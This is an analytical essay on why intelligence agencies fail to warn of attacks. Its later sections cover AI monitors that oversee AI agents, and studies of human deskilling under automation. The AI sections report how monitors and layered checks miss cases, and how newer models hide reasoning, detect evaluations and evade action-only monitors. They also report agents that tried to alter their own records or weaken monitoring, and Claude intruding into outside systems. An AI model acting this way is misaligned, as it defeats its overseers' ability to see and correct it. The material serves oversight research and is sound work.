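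The second link, that the shift weakened judgment, is the hardest to establish. Establishing it would require comparing one agency's forecasts before and after the shift, on questions of similar difficulty, and none of the inquiries into these cases did this. Israeli officers' testimony about 2023 is the best substitute, but much of it is anonymous.

Bad judgment led to failures of warning, but the most damaging beliefs mostly originated outside technical collection. Israel's view of what Egypt needed came from genuine Egyptian documents, and the American view of India came largely from the restraint of earlier Indian governments. Technical collection had more effect on how long such beliefs lasted. Silent listening devices and routine-looking photographs seemed to confirm them, and in Iraq, truck sightings seemed to confirm a belief that analysts already held.

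Slow recovery is well supported, but it depends very little on the other three links. Training a case officer takes just as long whether the agency cut the previous ones to buy satellites or to save money. None of the seven cases has strong evidence for all four links.

### Too many signals, or too few

Scholars were explaining surprise attacks long before anyone blamed data mining for them. In 1941, American codebreakers could read Japan's most secret diplomatic messages and Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves, yet the attack on Pearl Harbor was a complete surprise. *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) argues that the true signals were mixed with a mass of irrelevant or misleading information, which Wohlstetter called noise, and that it became obvious which was which only after the attack.

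This accounts for the missed hijackers of 2001 better than a shift to technology does. The agencies had a name, a visa and an intercepted mention of a "Khaled", but these were scattered among thousands of other leads. It also fits the night before the Hamas attack, when different officers had different pieces of information. It does not fit Iran, where Washington had too little information about ordinary people.

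Wohlstetter's account is partly compatible with the popular story, because machines that collect more signals also collect more noise. James Schlesinger made a similar complaint in 1971. The foreword to Wohlstetter's book adds a different problem, a "poverty of expectations". If nobody expects India to test a nuclear weapon, removing the noise from the photographs will not help much.

### Why reform keeps disappointing

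The political scientist Richard Betts (1978) argues in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that no reorganisation can prevent such failures, because many sources of error are dilemmas in which fixing one problem creates another. For example, a rule to rely more on finished analysis would have helped before the Cyprus crisis of 1974, when American decision-makers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports. The same rule would have done harm before the October 1973 war, when analysts dismissed raw warning signs because the finished analysis was that war was unlikely.

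False alarms create a similar dilemma. According to Michael Handel, a scholar of surprise attacks whom Betts cites, David Elazar thought war more likely in May 1973 than his intelligence officers did. When no war came, he lost credibility, which made it harder to raise the alarm again in October. He complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the officers.

Betts also matched six reforms proposed in Israel after the war to American counterparts, such as a central office for national estimates, but American intelligence had been surprised by the same war. He doubted the value of appointing people to argue against the accepted view, and the Israeli unit created to do this went unheeded in 2023.

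Betts blames major failures chiefly on leaders who dismiss correct warnings. This explanation fits both Israeli cases better than a technological one, and recent work on the 2023 failure tends to support it. Stein (2024) writes that there are "no technical or organizational fixes to the political roots of surprise". Jones and Pinfold (2025), in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, think the agencies deferred to assumptions set by the prime minister's office, though they also criticise over-reliance on technical intelligence. But Betts's emphasis on leaders does not fit Iraq, where most analysts were wrong themselves.

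More generally, his view that failure is always likely cannot explain why one agency fails more often than another. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws from Betts's work the paradox that accurate signals are always present before a major failure, yet failures happen anyway. The table's column on what people knew would therefore have entries even if every agency had been working well, so it cannot by itself show that anyone was negligent.

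### Beliefs that survive the evidence

Robert Jervis studied the Iran and Iraq cases and found that in both, people read ambiguous evidence in light of what they already expected. This tendency explains four of the wrong forecasts in the table (Iran, India, Iraq and Hamas) at least as well as technology does, because analysts would probably have read an agent's report the same way they read a photograph.

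The beliefs were often sensible, and Jervis points out in *Why Intelligence Fails* that many failures concern exceptions to rules that usually hold. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office man who reputedly served from 1903 to 1950. Every year colleagues warned him of war, and he told them they were wrong. "I was only wrong twice," he said. His forecasts were nearly always right, but they failed in the two years that mattered most.

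Jervis separates two meanings of failure. An estimate can turn out to be false, or it can fall short of what good analysts could have done with the information they had. Only the second is evidence of weak judgment. In his view, better work on Iran and Iraq would have made the agencies less certain but would not have fundamentally changed their conclusions. I think this is right about Iraq, where nobody had good evidence that Saddam had disarmed, and it limits how much we can fairly blame on lost expertise. Some of these events would have surprised even an agency with first-rate analysts.

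### Agencies that do not adapt

Amy Zegart focuses on organisations more than on how individuals think. In *Spying Blind* (2007), she argues that American leaders understood in the 1990s that terrorism was growing and that the agencies needed reform, but could not bring it about. She gives three reasons: agencies resist change, politicians and officials have little to gain from forcing it, and American government is too fragmented to impose it. Her best example is that the CIA had no watchlisting routine, and buying fewer satellites would not have created one.

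Responsible Statecraft (2021) published a rebuttal. The CIA's counterterrorism centre brought together officers from different disciplines and agencies without outside pressure, and a special unit was studying bin Laden long before he was well known. In early 2001 the agencies named terrorism, particularly from his group, as the main threat to the country. On this view, the agencies succeeded strategically and failed only to uncover the plot.

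Both accounts can be true, because setting up a new unit is easier than changing what thousands of people do every day. Zegart's explanation also fits the Defense HUMINT Service in 2002, which forwarded Curveball's reports but saw checking them as somebody else's job. It explains much less about Israel in 2023, because Unit 8200 had adapted quickly to a flood of digital data, and its critics think that adaptation was part of the problem.

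### Precise warnings and people willing to hear them

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl, a retired naval intelligence officer, compares failures with successes, which few of the others do. He argues that agencies need precise information about a particular attack, and decision-makers who will listen to it, more than they need imagination or better analysis. Broad strategic warnings, he says, are fairly easy to get but too general to act on.

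Dahl mainly compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, where the US Navy was waiting for the Japanese fleet. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, information was available, analysed and presented both times, but commanders before Midway, especially Admiral Chester Nimitz, were receptive. In the terrorist attacks Dahl studied, a lack of specific intelligence mattered about as much as unreceptive leaders.

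If Dahl is right, more technical collection can be a good investment, since intercepts are one of the better ways to learn about a particular attack. His account explains why Golda Meir mobilised within hours of Ashraf Marwan's last report, which described the plan and gave the day, after weeks of ambiguous signs had not persuaded her government to do so.

The Hamas attack is a harder test of Dahl's argument. Hanauer and Connell conclude that Israel had both strategic and tactical warning. Southern Command's leaders knew of Hamas's plan, but according to War on the Rocks, intelligence did not convey it to the relevant planners, and the command seems never to have updated its defences to counter it. Dahl could say that the leaders were not receptive, but this idea predicts little unless someone can measure receptiveness beforehand, because it is easy to infer afterwards from whether leaders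 acted.

### The successes that are missing from the table

All seven cases are in this comparison because something went wrong, or because someone thought it had. *Early Warning Revisited*, a paper on the Israeli army's website, notes that research on surprise has the same bias toward failures. Grabo adds that secrecy often hides the details of successful warnings; the public learned the true role of intelligence in the Second World War only decades later.

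Suppose, with invented numbers, that agencies rely mainly on technical collection in 80 crises out of 100, and misjudge one crisis in ten whatever method they use. Eight of the ten failures will then involve heavy reliance on technical collection. Nobody holds inquiries into the 72 crises that agencies judged correctly with the same method, so someone who reads only the inquiries will see technical collection in 80 percent of the failures and may well blame it. Counting all the successes too would show that the failure rate is the same for every method.

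In 1977, the year of the cuts to the clandestine service, Robert Bowie wanted Jervis to spend a year reviewing the CIA's major reports, but security officials objected. Jervis later concluded that they objected because of two secret sources: US taps on Soviet undersea cables, and a Polish colonel, Ryszard Kuklinski, who was handing over Warsaw Pact war plans. Technical and human collection were thus both succeeding at a time that the popular story treats as one of decline.

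Comparisons within a case, such as the one between the consuls and the embassy in Iran, help a little with this bias.

Technical collection has also succeeded in agencies that failed elsewhere. A year after the Hamas attack, Israel blew up the pagers and radios of Hezbollah members and then killed the group's leader, Hassan Nasrallah. Jones and Pinfold argue that the system that made this possible was also partly to blame for the failure in Gaza. The pager operation had taken ten years to prepare, and finding targets is a different task from judging whether an enemy is about to attack.

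### The warning before Russia invaded Ukraine

The American and British warning of 2022 is the best public example of success. On 18 February President Joe Biden said that Russia would invade Ukraine within days, and on 24 February it did (The Intercept, 2022). *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) describes how the two governments knew.

Some of the evidence was the kind satellites have always been good at finding. Russian units that had moved for a large exercise in September 2021 did not go home, and their ammunition stayed with them. In December, American officials counted 70,000 troops near Ukraine and thought there could be 175,000 early in the new year. Pictures showed the arrival of the support units an army needs to sustain an invasion. Later came medical supplies, including blood, which Russia would be unlikely to send if it were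 bluffing. Much of this was public, because commercial satellites were photographing the build-up and Russians were posting videos of it.

None of that revealed whether Vladimir Putin would give the order. American officials said they had also penetrated Russia's political and military leadership and learned its plans in "extraordinary detail". By October 2021 they thought a major attack was likely. Britain's listening agency, GCHQ, and its foreign intelligence service, MI6, also contributed, with MI6 reporting on Russian intentions. How the Americans penetrated the Russian leadership is still secret. NDU Press (2023) says only that the disclosed material pointed to "significant human or digital penetrations", so outsiders cannot tell how much of the intelligence came from spies and how much from technical collection.

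Walton (2022) writes in *Can Intelligence Tell How Far Putin Will Go?* that Cold War archives show accurate warnings about intentions and capabilities seldom if ever came from a single kind of intelligence, so he would expect a mixture.

French military intelligence had a clear picture of the Russian build-up, but thought an invasion would be so costly that Putin would choose something else. Gustafson and colleagues call this mirror imaging, assuming that an opponent reasons as you do. Allies' intelligence changed French minds only on the evening before the attack. Germany's foreign intelligence chief was in Ukraine when it began, and Ukraine's own government had doubted the warnings. Neither a clear picture of the build-up nor the American warning was enough to ensure that a government expected the invasion.

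The Americans made some mistakes. They suggested 20 January and 16 February as possible invasion dates, but Russia did not invade on either. For weeks they said that Putin had not yet decided, which was probably true. The Washington Times (2022) reported that officials admitted the agencies had overrated Russia's forces and expected Ukraine to lose quickly. Counting tanks by satellite does not show how well an army will fight. The agencies thus judged Russia's intentions better than its capabilities, although technical collection is usually expected to reveal capabilities better.

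The warning did not stop the war either, though it gave Ukraine's allies time to send weapons and agree on a response. Still, anyone who argues that heavy spending on machines ruins an agency's judgment has to explain how the country that spends the most got this warning right.

### Mechanisms in several cases, and in one

These mechanisms appear in at least two of the seven cases:

- Officials took silence as reassurance without asking how likely a signal was to reach them. Israeli leaders did this in 1973, American officials did it over India, and Shin Bet managers did it in 2023 when they waited for confirmation of their source's report.
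- Collection outgrew the staff who examined it. This was true of the United States in 1971 and 1998, and of Unit 8200 before it turned to data mining.
- A correct warning, or information that could have produced one, stopped short of anyone who would act on it. This happened in both Israeli cases, in Iran and before September 2001.
- Protecting a source made it less useful. Eli Zeira kept his devices off, British intelligence hid a report from the specialists who could have tested it, and Israeli officers in 2023 avoided visible preparations.
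- Earlier alarms weakened later ones. Elazar suffered from this in 1973, and so did Pakistan, whose warnings about India had been coming since 1974. The false alarm of spring 2023 may be another example.
- The adversary learned what the watchers could see. India hid its work from satellites, and Egypt and Hamas kept important plans off channels that Israel could hear.
- Lost expertise was slow to replace, as the CIA found after the 1990s. Israel's programme to teach Arabic again points the same way, but most of its results are still to come.

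Only one of these problems, collecting more than staff could examine, comes mainly from buying machines. The others can also happen with spies. In 1973, for example, some Israeli analysts were reassured because they had heard nothing from Marwan.

Other mechanisms are each supported by only one case. In Iran, a technical system may have led officials to avoid the people they needed to understand. In Iraq, analysts may have mistaken more photographs for more activity. The claim that software displaced people who understood the language and the report that commanders could not tell an algorithm's findings from an agent's both come from Israel in 2023.

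## Where AI now does the monitoring and assessment

Unit 8200 gave software much of the work of searching intercepts and finding targets. By late 2026, AI companies were using AI to monitor their own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks, such as writing and running code, with little supervision. Outsiders know less about what work American intelligence agencies have handed over to AI, but researchers have tested AI on some of the same work.

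### What AI can do for analysts

The most detailed evidence concerns open-source intelligence, which uses material that anyone can read or buy. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies of AI in this field and in related work on computer security. Older software did one fixed job at a time, such as collecting web pages or picking out names. A language model can write the search queries, extract people and places from the results, combine material from several sources and draft a report. An AI agent can also choose its own tools and decide after each result what to look up next.

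How good AI seems at this work depends on the test. In one study, 25 language models and 30 human experts answered multiple-choice questions on computer security. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, got 91 percent right, while the experts averaged 72 percent. In another study, models did something closer to an analyst's daily work. They had to sort through a stream of reports, research the important ones and write an assessment that people responding to an attack could use. None described complex attackers well enough to meet analysts' standards.

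AI has improved quickly, so neither result is a good guide to the strongest models of late 2026. But the contrast between them suggests that a high score on questions with set answers is weak evidence of how well a model would do work in which someone must first decide which questions to ask.

There is almost no evidence on how often these systems make things up. More than twenty of the studies raise this concern, but only one measured the rate from start to finish in an open-source intelligence system. It found 4 percent, under favourable conditions that other researchers cannot reproduce. If each statement in a report independently had a 4 percent chance of being false, a report with 25 statements would have a 64 percent chance of containing at least one falsehood. Researchers also tested AI agents only in friendly conditions, although an adversary could plant false material for them to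 collect.

Palmieri and colleagues recommend using AI for collection and triage (sorting material by how much attention it deserves). Analysts would remain responsible for verification, reporting and advice to decision-makers. The House Intelligence Committee went further, advising the agencies to also use AI for analysis and warning, under human oversight.

When people stay in charge of verification, they may catch a false report that the AI passes on, but they can't catch its mistake when it discards a true one, because they never see that report.

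### What the CIA's journal published about spies

In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in March 2026, Mulligan (2026) argues that AI will make human sources more valuable. He writes mainly about what case officers should do and makes few claims about what they already do. He was a CIA officer from 2008 to 2014 and now works at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation.

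Mulligan argues in part that as AI makes good technical collection cheaper, America's rivals will have more of it too. High-quality satellite pictures were once available only to countries that could launch satellites, but now anyone can order commercial pictures with a resolution of about 30 centimetres and find free software online to analyse them. He expects the remaining advantage to come from things that only people can find out, such as foreign leaders' intentions. He compares this to betting on horses, where statistical models made some gamblers rich in the 1980s. Every serious gambler now has them, so the odds already reflect the models' predictions.

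Mulligan also expects a large number of fakes. If an adversary used AI to generate ten false phone calls for every real call worth hearing, eavesdroppers would know what the callers said but not which calls were real. A human source might know that a particular call took place without knowing its content, so the agency would learn more from both sources together than from either alone.

Human sources can also use AI to deceive. A fabricator can give a language model his colleagues' names, the structure of his ministry and his own past reports, and get back a plausible story. Until recently, few fabricators could produce convincing photographs and documents without an intelligence service's help. CIA analysts believed Curveball partly because his technical descriptions were good, and a language model could now help someone with no engineering training write similar ones.

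Mulligan therefore wants the CIA to use AI in source validation. Small drones could check where an agent works and whom he meets. Software could also scan the agent's face for signs of lying. Mulligan cites a system that separated liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, but he expects worse results in the field.

Even software that is 98 percent accurate can make many false accusations when few agents lie. If a service had 1,000 agents, 20 of whom invented their reports, and the software was right 98 percent of the time about liars and honest agents alike, it would flag about 20 of each, so half of its accusations would be wrong. The service could use a flag as a reason to look again at an agent, but not as proof.

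He also suggests that an AI system handle the first contact with "walk-ins", volunteers who approach the CIA, because some are dangerous to meet. If the system turned away a genuine volunteer, the CIA might never learn what that person had to offer.

Mulligan's argument is about the value of one more human source. It could hold even if, as he grants, AI supplied better intelligence overall and fewer people had secrets to pass on. It does not show that the CIA can still recruit such sources, and Mulligan himself expects cheap cameras and pattern-matching software to make secret meetings much harder.

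In the same issue of Studies in Intelligence, Sean Barnes, a retired CIA officer, argues that language models may be something for analysts to study rather than trust with analysis. Analysts learn to ask who wrote a document and why, but a language model's report has no author with a motive to uncover, and its biases come from training data that nobody can fully trace.

Barnes is right that the usual questions do not work here, but an agency can check a model in ways it cannot check a spy, for example by giving it a thousand problems with known answers and counting the mistakes. This helps only if the problems resemble the real work and the model behaves the same way on tests as on that work.

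### How an AI monitor works

As an AI agent works, it leaves a record of the commands it runs, the results it gets and usually its written reasoning about what to do next. An AI monitor, often another language model, reads the actions, the reasoning or both and scores how suspicious they look. If the score is high enough, the company's system can block the action, send the record to a more thorough automated check or alert a person.

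Some monitors work while an AI agent is running, and others read the record afterwards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its internal use of both kinds in its *Risk Report* (2026). A live monitor can prevent harm, but it has to decide quickly, and each false alarm interrupts somebody's work. Reading the record afterwards allows more time, but the agent may already have done the damage.

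Companies use AI for monitoring and assessment mainly because of the volume of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

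Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did, and found three incidents. This search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed all of these and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

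A person who spent five minutes on each transcript and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 20,000 years to read the full set, and about 380 years to read only the flagged ones. Many transcripts would take much longer.

The scan found the four known incidents again, which was a useful but narrow check. All four happened in tests built by the same outside company, so finding them is little evidence of how well the scan would find a different kind of misconduct.

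### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated checks. The first uses activation probes, small detectors that read a model's internal numerical state instead of its text. A second model then reviews behaviour, an AI agent investigates, and a further stage of automated investigation follows. People handle the final response. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of its strongest, OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well.

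Companies have a good reason to use layers. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that AI agents complete a million sessions and 100 are harmful. A cheap first check flags 90 percent of the harmful sessions and 2 percent of the harmless ones. A stronger model then reviews everything flagged, and passes on 90 percent of the harmful sessions it reviews and 1 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
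|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the first check | 90 | about 20,000 |
| Sent to people | 81 | about 200 |

People now have about 281 sessions to read instead of a million, and more than a quarter of those 281 are real problems. But 19 harmful sessions never reach a person, and reading the 281 more carefully would not find them.

A random sample of 1,000 unflagged sessions would have about a 98 percent chance of containing none of those 19, so companies also need to test monitors on cases where they already know the answer. OpenAI uses recorded incidents and simulated attacks for this. It also audits current internal traffic and has people try to defeat the system.

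OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring as one of several methods. The company also runs fixed tests for known risks and stress-tests its models by trying to bring out bad behaviour. Monitoring adds evidence about how models behave in training and in real internal use, which may differ from their behaviour in tests.

### Whether the monitors cover enough

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the AI agents that companies run internally. Companies often build these monitors from their own models. The paper calls for independent evaluators to work inside a company and test its claims about monitoring. Among other things, the evaluators would check whether monitors run everywhere AI agents do, would detect an agent operating without permission, and are themselves trustworthy.

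A company could do well on one of these questions and badly on another. For example, it could have an excellent monitor but not have installed it on some systems. If a company builds the monitor and the AI agent from the same model, they may share a fault, and the monitor may then miss the behaviour it is supposed to catch.

The proposal comes from Apollo Research, which has a stake in this kind of work because it has announced a pilot with OpenAI. But there is independent evidence that outside checks are useful. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a review published by the evaluation organisation METR, found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's system as it stood on and before 21 July 2026.

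### Why AI systems are becoming harder to monitor

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studies monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on interviews with 25 experts to assess how this ability might decline. By December the institute had measurements, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the results for general readers.

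One of these properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitor could read it. AISI tested this with mathematics problems that models had to solve without showing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier models could only solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes. This suggests that a model can now do more of its reasoning without writing it down for a monitor to read, although solving a mathematics problem this way is not misconduct.

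Recent models were also better at leaving something out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to. They still had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models do it without instructions. In a simulated test where the monitor had access only to the models' actions, recent models got past it more often than earlier ones.

AISI also looked for signs that models suspected they were being tested. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. In OpenAI's own tests, AI agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after researchers told them a monitor was watching.

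The 96 percent figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in nearly every run. It also would not show that the model could tell tests from ordinary work if the model raised the possibility of being tested equally often in both.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a measure published by Anthropic that comes closer to behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state to look for cases in which the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. It found this in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic reveals little about how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed. Without that information, nobody can work out from the 43 percent how much better the model looks in tests than in ordinary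 use.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misconduct that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. Some evidence for this comes from OpenAI's reports of AI agents that tried to alter their own records or weaken the monitoring of internal work. According to 凤凰网科技, the agents' written reasoning remained transparent in those cases. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind both report that their newest models are harder to monitor than earlier ones, and AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

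### The case for delegation

It is fair to compare AI monitoring with what people could do in the time available, which is often nothing. Nobody was going to read 481 million transcripts, just as nobody examined much of America's satellite imagery in 1998. An imperfect AI reader can be a large improvement over no reader.

AI is also fast and can work at any hour. On the night before India's nuclear tests, the evidence went hours without a senior review. A modern system could have examined the pictures within minutes, without waiting for someone to arrive at the office, though it might have called the activity routine, as human specialists had earlier. If an AI agent can do damage in seconds, a person who reads the record the next morning is too late to prevent it.

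AI monitors are also more consistent than human reviewers, who tire and differ in how strict they are. A company can apply the same instructions to every transcript, and it can rerun the monitor on old records after finding a new kind of misconduct, as Anthropic did when it widened its search. But a monitor with a blind spot may miss the same thing every time, whereas a group of people with different habits might catch it.

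AI does some tasks better than the people who would otherwise do them. Israel's software searched photographs far faster than analysts could, and even a language model from 2024 did better than the average expert on the computer security quiz. This advantage matters more as AI agents take on harder technical work, because a reviewer who cannot follow a proof or complicated code is unlikely to notice a problem in it, while another strong model might.

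These arguments are strongest for the first reading. In the example above, people would receive 281 sessions out of a million. At half an hour each, that is about 140 hours of work, which 18 people could finish in a day. A company could therefore have people make the final judgment on every session the monitors escalate, as long as they stay skilled enough to disagree with the monitors.

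## Whether people lose judgment when AI does the work

A company that has AI monitors do the first reading and leaves the difficult cases to people needs those people to stay good at difficult cases. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why they might not. She was writing about industrial control rooms, where engineers automated whatever they could and left operators to watch the machinery and take over when it failed. Taking over is the hardest part of the job because it happens suddenly and in unusual conditions, but operators get little practice because they seldom run the plant themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) sums up her argument as the irony that the more a system can do, the more its operators' skills and grasp of the situation decline, leaving them least prepared when they are most needed.

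The historical cases can't show whether relying on machines weakened analysts' judgment, because nobody measured what the analysts could do without them. Researchers have recently tried to measure this in other occupations, mainly medicine and programming, and a few have tested soldiers.

### Three ways to miss a machine's mistake

An expert may overlook an error in an AI system's work because years of relying on the system have weakened the skill needed to see it. A newcomer may overlook it because he learned the job with AI and never acquired the skill. Someone who has the skill may also fail to use it because the machine has already supplied an answer or has raised no alarm, which is called automation bias.

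Skill loss in experts, weaker learning in newcomers, and automation bias look the same in an accident report, but they need different tests. Testing for skill loss requires measuring what experts can do unaided before and after AI arrives. Testing for weaker learning requires training some newcomers with AI and some without. Testing for automation bias requires giving people bad advice on problems they could have solved alone. The three also differ in how long they last. A skilled person who deferred to the machine can check more carefully the next day, but a newcomer who never learned the job may need years of training.

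### Experienced doctors on days without AI

The best-known evidence that experts get worse after working with AI comes from four Polish clinics that perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors there, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Late in 2021 the clinics installed software that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. Doctors had it on some days and not others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before it arrived with those from the three months after.

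Before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without it. Detection fell at all four clinics. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

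The clinics also became busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload might explain the fall.

The results from days with the software on give some support to Osmani's doubt. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a higher rate than they managed unaided during the same period but lower than their rate before the software arrived. The doctors may have become careless enough to cancel out the software's help. But busier clinics or healthier patients would also have lowered detection, with or without the software, and after adjustment for differences among patients,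 the drop from the earlier rate to 25.3 percent could be chance.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost a skill. A doctor used to seeing boxes around polyps may search less carefully on a day without them. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who can rely on the software to spot polyps may practise spotting them less, and put more effort into exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. They call this skill reallocation, and think it becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need if the automation is missing or misleading. Budzyń and two of his co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions.

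Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since tested whether any loss lasts, in a Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without detection software, then with it, then without it again, and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

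| | Before the software | While using it | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, but neither they nor the experienced doctors were measurably better or worse after it was turned off. Of the six experienced doctors, three then found polyps more often than at the start and three found them less often.

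Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish effect may therefore be real but temporary, which would make it more like a lapse of attention than a lost skill. This is plausible, and Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, is well placed to compare them. But the Norwegian result for experienced doctors is also compatible with a fall from 28 percent to about 23, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had gained well over a year of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss.

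An organisation that relies on AI every day is in the same position as the Polish doctors. It needs people who can step in while they are still used to the software, so a lapse could do harm even if it would disappear some months after the AI was removed.

### Learning a job with AI

The evidence about newcomers is stronger because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. Shen and Tamkin did this with 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code), then tested everyone without AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the developers who had used AI scored 17 percent lower and had not finished the learning task significantly faster. If scores followed a bell curve, a typical developer in the AI group scored lower than about three quarters of the other group.

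The working programmers in the experiment learned less of something new, but the experiment did not show that they forgot anything they already knew. Experts in any field become beginners again whenever their tools or subjects change, as the CIA's Soviet specialists did when al-Qaeda became the main target.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered. Fan (2026) recounts in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that, in screen recordings, developers who handed the work to the AI learned least, while those who stayed engaged with the problem kept up better. But the developers chose how to work, so the engaged ones may have been more motivated or more able to begin with.

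A larger trial that Fan reviews avoids this problem by varying the AI. Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school mathematics students an ordinary chatbot, a version that offered hints instead of solutions, or no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48 percent but lowered scores on a later unaided exam by 17 percent. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127 percent, and its users did not do detectably worse on the exam than students without AI.

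Some trials found that AI helped people learn. In one that Fan describes, 211 people took supervised tests, and those who had studied with an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher without it. Most of this gain remained a week later. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a trial with 187 dental students in Wuhan. After a week of training, those who had ChatGPT as well as instructional videos scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on an unaided virtual-reality test than those who had only the videos.

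Colonoscopy has also produced a hopeful result. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with detection software and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients and the others in 30.3 percent. Frequent alerts during training may have taught the AI-trained doctors to look longer and more thoroughly. However, although the study covered 6,000 patients, it compared only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training, so one or two naturally gifted people could have produced the difference.

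When people work with AI, it is hard to tell from the quality of their work that they are learning less. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which people did better on logic puzzles while they could ask AI for help than they did afterwards without it. A manager who sees only the assisted work would overestimate how well people can do without AI.

Using AI may also leave people knowing less about work they are responsible for. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 students right after a programming session. Of those who had worked without AI, 85 percent could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48 percent of those who had used it. Code is harder to review for someone who hardly knows what is in it, though a student who forgets a line can still be a good programmer.

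### Soldiers who get advice from a machine

No published experiment appears to have tested automation bias in working intelligence analysts under realistic conditions. Two military experiments come closest, and neither found the blind obedience that critics of military AI expect.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. The cadets then usually received a recommendation, which they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same exercise in 2022.

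On the easier pictures, the cadets switched to a wrong answer recommended by the AI in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public did so in 9 percent. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right, so this mistake was impossible. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the public.

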